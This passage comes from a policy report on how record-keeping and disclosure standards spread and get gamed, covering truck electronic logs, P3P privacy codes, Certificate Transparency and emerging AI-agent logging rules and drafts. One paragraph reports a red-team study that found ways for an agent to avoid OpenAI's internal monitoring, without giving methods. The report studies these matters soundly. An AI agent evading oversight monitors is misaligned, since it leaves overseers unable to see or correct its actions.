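Many large carriers had installed electronic logs voluntarily before the deadline, so the rule changed little for them. It changed much more for small carriers and drivers who owned their own trucks, most of whom still used paper. The method therefore uses the large carriers to estimate roughly what would have happened without the rule. If crashes rose by 2% among large carriers and 7% among small ones, for instance, the estimated effect of the rule would be about five percentage points.

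Compliance with the limits on hours improved greatly, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But speeding and other unsafe driving increased, and crashes did not fall as predicted and may have risen. Scott and colleagues explain this with offence displacement, the idea from criminology that stopping people from breaking one rule leads them to break another.

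A driver who used to drive for 12 hours at 62 miles an hour, while writing down 11, covered 744 miles. Covering the same distance in 11 hours means averaging almost 68, so the driver has an incentive to drive faster. Delays at warehouses add to the pressure because the 14-hour period keeps running while a driver waits to load. An ELD records these waits but doesn't shorten them. Karen Levy, who interviewed truckers for a book on these devices, says in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that many consider such waiting and low pay to be the industry's real problems.

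The finding on crashes is less certain than the one on hours. Demand for freight was unusually strong in 2018, which may have drawn in inexperienced drivers or rewarded speed, especially at small carriers. The comparison with large carriers removes this effect only if the strong demand affected both groups equally. Even the improvement in compliance may be somewhat overstated, because inspectors measure it by reading the logs, and a log that falsely shows ten hours of driving counts as evidence of compliance.

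The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of inspectors and other officials, later analysed inspections from 12–14 May 2026 together with two years of carriers' crash records. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than the others. This may seem to favour the devices, since we would expect more crashes if tampering lets tired people keep driving.

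But CVSA cautions that it found only associations. The same carriers also had more vehicles that inspectors ordered off the road, and false logs don't cause mechanical problems such as worn brakes. A company that falsifies logs probably neglects safety in other ways too, so much of the difference in crashes could remain even if its logs were honest. The study is good evidence that inspectors should look closely at carriers caught tampering, but it doesn't answer Scott and colleagues' question about what happens when a whole industry has to install the devices. FreightWaves reported that the government could not confirm that the rule had made roads safer.

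The records may still be useful. Drivers who work legal hours may be better rested, and they can use an accurate log to refuse an employer who demands longer hours. The extra speeding may be roughly cancelling out a real benefit.

An oversight standard for AI agents could have a similar result if it measured something too far from the harm. Suppose it required deployers to record a person's approval for every purchase. The deployer in the Lisbon case could comply by showing the traveller a button for each step, and she might press "approve" without learning that the fare was non-refundable. Every purchase would have a recorded approval, but travellers would lose as much money as before. Researchers could detect the problem with ELDs because police record crashes independently of the logs. For AI travel agents, the equivalent might be banks' records of refund disputes, which don't depend on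 the deployer's account of what its agents did.

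## Web browsers as enforcers: P3P privacy statements and Certificate Transparency

A web browser can enforce a disclosure standard every time someone opens a page, by rejecting a website's data or refusing to load the site, whereas trucking regulators can remove a dishonest device from their register only after somebody has caught it. Two standards spread mainly because browsers enforced them. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites describe their privacy practices in short codes, but thousands of sites sent codes that were false or meaningless. Certificate Transparency got the companies that vouch for websites' identities to publish the certificates they issue, and it exposed serious failures at one of the largest.

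### Privacy policies in three-letter codes

The W3C published P3P in 2002. The standard let a site put its privacy policy in a machine-readable file, which a browser could compare with the user's preferences so that the user didn't have to read the legal text.

A site could also send a summary, called a compact policy, along with a cookie. A cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores and sends back on later visits. Cookies keep people logged in, but an advertiser whose ads appear on many sites can also use them to recognise the same person on each one. Engineers call these third-party cookies, because they come from a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting. A hypothetical hotel company that advertises on other sites might send this:

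```
P3P: CP="NON ADM IVDo OUR STP ONL PUR"
```

| Code | Subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `NON` | Access | People cannot see the data the company holds about them |
| `ADM` | Purpose | Running the website |
| `IVDo` | Purpose | Making decisions about an identified person, such as which hotels to recommend, unless the person opts out |
| `OUR` | Recipient | Only the company and its contractors |
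| `STP` | Retention | Only as long as the stated purpose requires |
| `ONL` | Category | Email address or other online contact details |
| `PUR` | Category | Purchases |

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) makes compact policies optional but requires a site that sends one to do so in good faith. Sites declare only the practices they engage in, so a missing code implies that the site does not engage in that practice. Browsers must treat a code they don't recognise as absent, which left room for new codes.

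Each rule is reasonable, but together they make a browser treat a policy made entirely of nonsense as a declaration that the site does nothing with the data. The longer policy files had a safeguard against this: anyone who extended the vocabulary could mark the extension as mandatory, which signaled to older software that it could not understand the policy without the extension. The compact codes had no such marker.

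### How Internet Explorer chose cookies

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, before the W3C had finished the standard. Microsoft (2001) explained that the browser would accept, downgrade or deny a cookie depending on its compact policy and whether it came from a third party. By default, it rejected third-party cookies that had no compact policy, or whose policy disclosed the use of personally identifiable information without letting people opt in or out. The hotel company's cookie would pass because the "o" in `IVDo` stands for opt-out. Without that letter, the browser would reject the cookie.

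At first this put pressure on companies. eWeek's *IE* (2001) reported that the new browser was causing problems for some internet firms. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* quotes an AOL Time Warner employee who worried that P3P would make the company itemise activities that its existing privacy policy left out, such as its use of cookies.

However, the browser could not see what a company did with the data on its own servers. A company that did not want to change or admit to its practices could send whatever codes the browser would accept.

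### The Carnegie Mellon study

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how often compact policies contained errors. Cranor had helped write the P3P standard. The researchers started with 52,156 web addresses that had compact policies in the records of a privacy search engine, then added 3,417 sites with TRUSTe privacy seals, the 100 most-visited sites and 75 advertising networks. After removing duplicates, they visited 55,636 addresses in August 2010 and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them.

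Comparing each policy with what the company really did would have been impossible at that scale, so they looked for mistakes that a program could detect in the codes themselves:

| Error | Addresses | Share of the 33,139 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 11,176 | 33.7% |
| A required type of code is missing | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| A code does not exist | 3,839 | 11.6% |
| The policy mentions analysing individuals but lists no data that could identify them | 3,977 | 12.0% |

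Some policies had several errors. The researchers left out one common mistake, an extra "a" that did not change the meaning, which would have added another 16%. But six domains, each hosting many sites, produced almost 40% of the faulty policies. Counting each domain's distinct policies only once lowered the error rate to 23.7%. The sample was not random, so the figures can't be generalized to the whole web.

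Internet Explorer didn't check for any of these errors. It searched only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory, so it would have accepted cookies with about 98% of the faulty policies. Amazon's policy consisted of the made-up code `AMZN`. Facebook's was `HONK` in 2009 and `DSP LAW` by 2010. Those last two codes are real, but they concern resolving disputes and disclose nothing about data.

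Many website owners had copied their P3P codes. Leon and colleagues found the incomplete policy `CAO PSA OUR` 2,756 times and traced it to a support page where Microsoft suggested it as a workaround for when Internet Explorer blocked a site's own cookies. Another policy, which appeared 4,360 times, came from a blog post where a blogger had promised that it would get a cookie past any privacy setting. This policy contained none of the errors in the table. The researchers looked for the privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found none for 15 of the sites, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the codes.

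This second group is the more serious problem for designers of conformance tests. If Internet Explorer had rejected invalid codes, Facebook could have replaced `HONK` with the policy from the blog. Leon and colleagues recommended that the browser check for errors but acknowledged that sites might then make other errors that are harder to detect automatically.

### The companies' replies

*A Loophole Big Enough for a Cookie to Fit Through* (Richmond, 2010) reports Cranor's estimate that more than half of the errors were deliberate. A Facebook engineer replied that the codes were not rich enough to describe the company's privacy policy and said he did not know where `HONK` had come from. Microsoft withdrew its support page and said the codes on it were only an example. TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on 134 sites with faulty compact policies, said its customers attested to the accuracy of their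 own policies.

In February 2012 Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* accused Google of using the same loophole. Google's compact policy began "This is not a P3P policy!" and gave the address of an explanation. The browser discarded every word as an unknown code and accepted the cookie. People could understand the message, but few would have seen it because browsers did not display these headers.

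In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone replied for Google that sites could not practically comply while offering newer features such as Facebook's "Like" button or signing in to other sites with a Google account. She also noted that Microsoft's own live.com and msn.com had faulty policies. Facebook stated in its header that it had no P3P policy and, on the linked page quoted by Cubrilovic, called the standard out of date. Wenning, an editor of the specification at the W3C, called that sort of claim self-serving.

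Google and Facebook's complaint about the P3P vocabulary had some merit, but the specification told sites to choose the closest codes and explain the rest in words, and it prohibited misleading statements. If the companies had published accurate policies, browsers might well have blocked their cookies.

Microsoft then added a setting that rejected any policy with an undefined code. Users had to turn it on themselves, according to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013). Leon and colleagues had noted that the vast majority of users never changed their privacy settings. By then no other mainstream browser supported P3P. Microsoft's *Legacy feature support changes* lists P3P as obsolete in Windows 10, and the W3C retired the specification in August 2018.

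Legal enforcement might have kept P3P from failing. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a binding statement to consumers, and the US Federal Trade Commission already pursued companies over deceptive written policies. But as of 2010, the FTC had not brought a case over deceptive P3P codes.

### Why anyone needed a public list of certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the site is not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that the browser trusts, signs the file.

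Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can generally issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a certificate for Google's domains, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had built the expected keys for its own domains into Chrome, so Chrome rejected the certificate. A user in Iran reported the warning, which exposed the attack. Most other domains had no such protection, and their owners had no reliable way to learn that a false certificate existed.

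Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to make such certificates visible. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes the process:

1. The authority prepares a "precertificate" with the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It sends the precertificate to several public logs, run by different organisations.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set time.
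4. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
5. A browser that visits the site checks for enough timestamps from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it shows an error page.

The original Certificate Transparency logs typically had 24 hours to add a certificate after promising to include it. For logs in a newer format, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* limits this to one minute. Website owners don't have to do anything.

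### A tree with four entries

An operator could still sign a timestamp and never add the entry, or delete an entry later. Each log therefore organises its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, and H means "the hash of":

```
                 root = H(ab, cd)
                /                \
        ab = H(a, b)          cd = H(c, d)
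         /       \             /       \
    a = H(A)  b = H(B)    c = H(C)  d = H(D)
```

(Real logs also mark the bottom row differently from the rows above, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.) The operator signs the root along with the number of entries and the time. Changing any certificate would change the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies just two hashes, `d` and `ab`. Someone who has certificate C can do the rest:

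```
c    = H(C)
cd   = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)     compare with the signed root
```

If the result matches, C is in the tree. The proof grows much more slowly than the log because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. For a log with a billion entries, a proof needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

A different proof shows that the log has only grown. When the log had three entries, its root was H(ab, c). To connect that root to the new one, the operator supplies `ab`, `c` and `d`, and the checker calculates both:

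```
old root = H(ab, c)
new root = H(ab, H(c, d))
```

If the operator had replaced B with another certificate in the meantime, `ab` would have changed, and no single value of `ab` would produce both signed roots. The operator could hide the replacement only by finding two inputs with the same hash, which is practically impossible.

IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone who has a signed timestamp can later demand a proof of inclusion from the log. If the log cannot provide one, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. Browsers can load a page without the delay of waiting for this proof.

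A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to a victim and the other to everybody else. Each tree would pass every test on its own, so people have to compare the roots they received to detect the trick. Requiring timestamps from more than one operator makes this attack harder because the operators would have to collude.

### From a few certificates to almost all of them

In 2015, Chrome began requiring timestamps for "extended validation" certificates, an expensive type that includes a company's legal name. It extended the rule to all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that October. Firefox followed on desktop in 2025. Ayer writes that authorities now log billions of certificates every year.

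Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who did not need browsers to accept them, and some customers wanted this because a public log reveals the names of their private servers. That option has largely disappeared. Google required authorities in Chrome's programme to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026 (DigiCert, 2026). DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, stopped letting customers opt out on 1 June.

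### What the logs exposed and what they miss

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said this was an internal test and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's count rose to 164 certificates for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then made Symantec log every certificate it issued. In January 2017 Ayer found more improper certificates in the logs, and the investigation that followed led Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in 2018.

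A log does not help if nobody notices the entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft's software did. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and acknowledged that its monitoring should have caught them. Fina said it had issued them for testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

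The logs also cannot show whether an authority was right to issue a certificate, which usually only the domain's owner can tell. They don't expose a thief who steals the key to a legitimate certificate, or a fraudster who properly obtains a certificate for a misspelled version of a bank's domain.

Certificate Transparency logs can also fail. In 2020 DigiCert had to retire one of its logs after intruders broke into a server and might have obtained the signing key. In 2021 one wrong bit appeared in a hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and DigiCert signed a root that included it. Nobody could produce a certificate to match the hash, and correcting it would have broken the proof that the log had only grown, so browser makers had to phase the log out. They had planned for such failures. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a timestamp can still count if the log issued it before being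 retired.

Google also tests the logs continuously. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists requirements that include 99% availability and valid proofs. Chrome's monitoring software checks whether certificates appear in the logs and whether each tree is consistent, and engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Operators still make mistakes. In January 2026, the operator of a log for certificates that expired in late 2025 took it offline while Chrome still listed it as usable. Ayer pointed out the error the same day in the discussion under *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026).

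### Changing the format in 2025 and 2026

The IETF published a second version of Certificate Transparency, but Ayer calls it "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with everything already in use. A format called static-ct-api is now replacing the original, and it stores the tree as ordinary files that are cheaper to serve. People who read the logs had to rewrite their software, but authorities could keep submitting certificates as before.

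While the two formats overlapped, Chrome accepted timestamps from the new logs but still required at least one from an old log, in case the new software failed. In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed dropping that condition (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). Let's Encrypt, which runs logs as well as issuing certificates, scheduled its old-format logs to shut down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 use the new format.

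The new logs still caused one problem, because they fill in a timestamp's "extensions" field, which the old logs always left empty. Authorities only had to copy the field, but Cybertrust Japan always left it empty. This invalidated the signature, and browsers rejected its certificates. Cybertrust Japan could have made this mistake for years without anyone noticing, because with the old logs an empty field was correct.

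In December 2025 Ayer, whose company sells a monitoring service, also found 16 authorities issuing certificates that relied on logs not yet usable in every major browser. Google had set a 70-day timer for its new logs instead of a 30-day one, and Apple's list lacked two of DigiCert's logs. The authorities could have avoided the problem by checking Google's and Apple's published lists. A week later, only five had fixed it. Visitors to the affected websites got error pages.

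These episodes show how much depends on a few browser makers. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate search service MerkleMap, objects that Google promoted the new format through Chrome's market position instead of through a standards body. The objection is fair even if the format is better. Chan and colleagues had a similar worry about approved identifiers for AI agents, since companies that can refuse service can also dictate the standard.

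### Why one worked and the other didn't

Internet Explorer never checked whether a site's P3P policy was true. It rejected a cookie with no policy but accepted one with an unrecognised code such as `HONK`, so the easiest response for sites was to send a meaningless code. With Certificate Transparency, by contrast, browsers require a signature from someone other than the certificate authority and show an error page if the authority sends nonsense. A badly copied extensions field was enough to make a certificate useless.

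However, stricter checking would have helped P3P only to a limited extent. Certificates are public, and a domain's owner can look at the log and recognise a false one. But a company handles people's email addresses on private servers, and a Merkle tree cannot show whether the company sold them. A log of P3P policies could have proved what a company had promised and when, which would have been useful to a regulator willing to investigate.

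Certificate Transparency also needed cooperation from fewer organizations. A limited number of certificate authorities had to change their software, and losing Chrome's acceptance would have ruined their business. P3P needed accurate statements from many thousands of websites. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to make much use of those statements, and stricter blocking would have broken features its users wanted. Both systems depended on a browser's power to refuse whatever didn't comply. Signed syslog messages offered strong evidence too, but no gatekeeper required them and few developers implemented them.

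Airlines could act as gatekeepers for AI travel agents like the one in the Lisbon case. If they gave better service to agents whose requests included the words "approved by the user", deployers would soon add those words to every request. An airline could instead require proof that the deployer had entered the agent in a public log, which anyone could check. The log would help establish who was responsible for the booking, but the traveller would still need other evidence that she had asked for a refundable fare.

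## Laws, drafts and pledges on recording agent activity

As of December 2026, no official standard specifies what the deployer in the Lisbon case should record about its agent. The European Union has passed a logging law, but it does not yet apply and probably would not cover travel bookings. Most of the technical documents that could fill the gap are drafts, and AI companies' latest promises are voluntary.

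### The EU's logging duty

The EU AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law would therefore cover the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined.

The Act places duties on a system's "provider", which sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and on its "deployer", which uses it at work. For example, a company that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer. The company behind the Lisbon agent would be a provider if it offered the agent under its own brand.

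The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. For most systems, the article does not list the events or fields to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as police software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of suspects. Those logs must contain at least:

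- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- who verified the result

This list is not the general rule, although BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, gives almost the same four items as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand access to these logs from the provider, but the Act gives a rejected job applicant no similar right. Six months is also short for a hiring system, whose biases may take years to appear. By comparison, US brokers must keep routine messages for three years.

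These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. The final amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set fixed dates instead. The logging rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

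### The standards behind Article 12

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how two planned standards divide the work on AI logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links the requirements to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The two standards could therefore affect what companies record more than the brief text of Article 12 does.

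ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in November 2025 that leaves most choices about logging to the company. The company must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. Possible triggers include software errors, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and interventions by human overseers. Even timestamps are only recommended (log entries "should be timestamped").

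But the company must explain and justify its criteria in the system's technical documentation. It must also document any limits it sets for privacy or storage reasons, and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. If an agent's log omitted payments, an auditor could therefore ask for the written reason. This is better than a syslog message, which marks a missing value with a dash and no explanation, but the written reason would not recover the payment records.

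CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft of May 2026, also lets the provider decide how traceable its system should be, but it adds specific requirements for more serious risks. For example, if a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. A developer could therefore log that a booking confirmation did not arrive, which a trace of completed steps might not show.

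The European draft defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. A non-refundable fare would probably not count as harm, even if the travel agent were otherwise high-risk.

Both standards are unfinished. In June 2026, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was open for comments. The European draft had been due in February 2025. A standards catalogue now lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

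Europe's main standards bodies have tried to publish standards faster. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its public consultation had a positive result, and that they would save any comments for the next version. Standards come out sooner this way, but companies may have to build to a text with known problems. In June 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced the programme's first finished standard, which covers quality management.

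*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. For example, a hiring system's log might contain every recommendation it made without showing whether a recruiter read the applications before accepting those recommendations.

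### NIST and the identity of agents

In the US, NIST is working on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. This would let an organisation's systems distinguish agents from employees, and link each agent's actions to its own identity and to the user it acts for.

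The records would mainly serve the organisation running the agent. The project's first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as those the airline faces. The paper does not propose any fields, but it includes questions for readers about which metadata an agent's identity needs and how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) NIST plans to build an example system with commercial products and publish a voluntary guide to it.

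NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes logs misleading. If the traveller did this, the airline's log would show that she booked the seat herself. NIST's staff recommend giving each agent separate credentials tied to its user. They concede that this is harder for consumer services, where the business receiving a request has little control over the agent, and that the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path".

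They also warn against asking people for permission too often. Users who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so a log of approvals may be poor evidence of consent.

### Signed requests and agent IDs

An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated clients to sign their web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method in a September draft. If the Lisbon deployer used it, a request to the airline might include these headers, shortened here:

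```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://trip-booker.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1773480000; expires=1773480300;
                 keyid="q7Xf..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature:       sig=:kT9w...:
```

The first header gives the web address where the deployer publishes its public keys. The airline fetches the keys, finds the one that matches `keyid` and uses it to check the signature. It can recognise the same deployer next time without a prior agreement.

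The signature protects only the parts of the request that the deployer includes in it:

| Part of the request | Must the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| The airline's host name or the full web address | Yes, at least one |
| The address of the signer's keys | Yes |
| When the signature was created and when it expires | Yes |
| The method (such as GET or POST) and the page | No, but recommended for a narrower signature |
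| The body, which might contain the fare and price | No; the sender can add a hash of the body and sign that |

The signature in the example covers only the host name (`@authority`) and the address of the keys. Anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expired. It expires after five minutes in this example, but the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The airline could use the stored signature to show that someone with the deployer's key had signed a request to it, but not that the request was for a non-refundable seat at 240 euros.

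Meunier and Major made the hash of the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory hash would make agents hold data in memory that they could otherwise send as they go. That is a good reason to exempt a search engine's crawler, but holding the data is a small burden for an agent making a purchase. A website can refuse a request and ask for a fuller signature, so an airline could require the hash for bookings but not for searches.

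Even a full signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the user authorised the purchase. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again with a new one. The method is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The September draft is the working group's own version and replaces an earlier one by the same Cloudflare and Google engineers. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. Some clients, including ChatGPT Agent, already sign their requests. Older deployments write the first header in a different format, which websites may still accept and can recognise by the quotation mark at the start of the value. Syslog receivers similarly tell old messages from new ones by a single character.

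A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a file in which the signer describes its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. A public register would let people add new fields. Without an outside check, the signer's stated purpose would be no more reliable than a P3P code.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes IDs for individual agent instances. An ID could distinguish the agent that booked a particular trip from thousands of others that the same deployer ran that day, and could carry certificates about the agent's behaviour. A separate mechanism would bind the agent to a legally accountable person or company, perhaps using existing login systems. An investigator could learn more from these than from a deployer's signature. But this is a research proposal, and it leaves open what an ID must contain, who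 would issue it and who could look up the person behind it.

### Competing formats for audit records

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. At least five drafts from 2026 concern records of what agents do, and none appears to have a working group's support.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives the most detailed list of fields. Every record must have 12, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the time, the type of action and its outcome. Each record also contains a hash of the one before it. Another 15 fields are optional, among them the model used, any human override, hashes of the input and output, and a digital signature. A deployer could therefore follow the format without recording which model the agent used or whether a person intervened.

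The August revision added a required field, `record_phase`, showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Under the earlier version, a log written entirely afterwards could pass as proof that a check had controlled the agent. When a check blocks an agent's decision, the software must now write the record first. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it must also write the record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

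This addition makes the `outcome` field harder to interpret. In a record written before a payment, "success" means a check allowed the payment, but in one written afterwards it means the payment went through. An analyst who counts every "success" could count one payment twice, or include a payment that the bank later declined.

A dishonest deployer could also write the record after the action and label it `pre_execution`. Sharif forbids this, but the record alone would not expose it. An optional timestamp from an independent service would help, because an investigator could see whether the supposed advance approval was timestamped later than the charge in the bank's records.

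The draft also misstates the law it is meant to help companies follow. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk logging duties, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks before the draft was published. It also wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards. A company could adopt the format for its technical merits, but the draft is not a reliable guide to compliance.

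Other drafts differ over who should write the record and what it should cover. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs each entry, so the agent cannot forge its own history. This protects outsiders only if the deployer does not control the operator. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want records from several parties that connect the user's intent, the permission given, any delegation to other agents and the final action. These records would suit the traveller's complaint well, but several companies would have to cooperate to produce them. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines a package of evidence for regulators, and *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) addresses whether an agent's recorded output matches what happened.

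Developers must choose between competing formats, as they once did with OpenTracing and OpenCensus, but now there are more formats and less software that supports them. Most will probably keep the OpenTelemetry fields their tools already produce, unless a customer or regulator asks for something else.

### What AI companies have promised and disclosed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

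Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors' usefulness will depend heavily on those standards. An auditor who can choose an agent's run and ask for its complete record could find problems that the company missed or left out of its reports, and would learn much more than one who reads only policies and summaries. The commitments cover the companies that build leading models and chips, so they would not apply to a small travel company that rents a model.

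OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the other pledges, this one states clearly what it covers. But the records are for OpenAI's own use, and they are about models in training and testing rather than agents that customers run.

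*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two outside researchers with deep access tested part of this system for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when testing began, so OpenAI's present coverage is a recent improvement. An auditor who checked only the existing logs would not have noticed the unmonitored runs.

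Staufer and colleagues' index is the best available survey of what agent developers disclose voluntarily. They found no published internal safety test results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

These figures predate the pledges. They also cover only what developers published, and a company can keep thorough internal logs without publishing anything about them. The sample covers prominent products, though, and smaller developers under less public scrutiny may well disclose less.

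### Privacy, cost and timing

Longer and more detailed logs can expose people's messages, purchases and health information. To limit this, ISO/IEC's draft requires companies to identify their privacy requirements and protect logged information accordingly, and Sharif's format stores hashes in place of raw personal data. If someone asks a company to erase their data, the company can replace a record with a "tombstone" that removes the contents but keeps the chain of hashes intact.

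Hashing protects privacy less when the original text is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a record concerns one of 500 employees can hash each name in the same format and see which one matches. Hashes also can't be read to learn what happened, so somebody has to have kept a copy of the original text, as with Figuera's receipts. Storing the text separately and restricting who can read it, as OpenTelemetry recommends, protects people better than hashing does and keeps the evidence.

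ISO/IEC also acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. For agents, Nian and colleagues' timings suggest that the delay would be negligible, and storage should be manageable. If the Lisbon agent wrote one record before and one after each of its seven steps, and every record reached the 64 kilobytes that Sharif recommends as a maximum, the trip's records would take up less than a megabyte. Records from a million such trips would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The larger expense is probably staff time, since people have to add the instrumentation, secure the records and read them. That expense would burden small deployers most, which is a reason to give low-risk agents lighter duties.

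The objection about timing is harder to answer, because a law that fixed a detailed list of fields in 2026 could have companies recording obsolete ones for years. ISO/IEC concedes that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and OpenTelemetry has changed its agent fields in release after release. According to comments to NIST published in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the pace of change is instead a reason to develop standards early and revise them often.

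Frequent revision works better for engineers, who can update their software, than for investigators, who have to compare records from different years. But waiting can also leave investigators without records. The EU's delay, which the Commission had linked to the missing standards, gives companies 16 more months before the Act requires their hiring systems to keep logs, and nobody will be able to reconstruct the decisions that go unrecorded in that time.

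## What the cases share and where they differ

The standards described so far spread for different reasons and failed in different ways, but the same few questions help explain most of them. A dash in the table means the case had no shared format to revise or extend.

| Case | Who gained from adopting it | Who could enforce it | What could stay empty | How versions coexisted | How others could extend it | How people gamed it |
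|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
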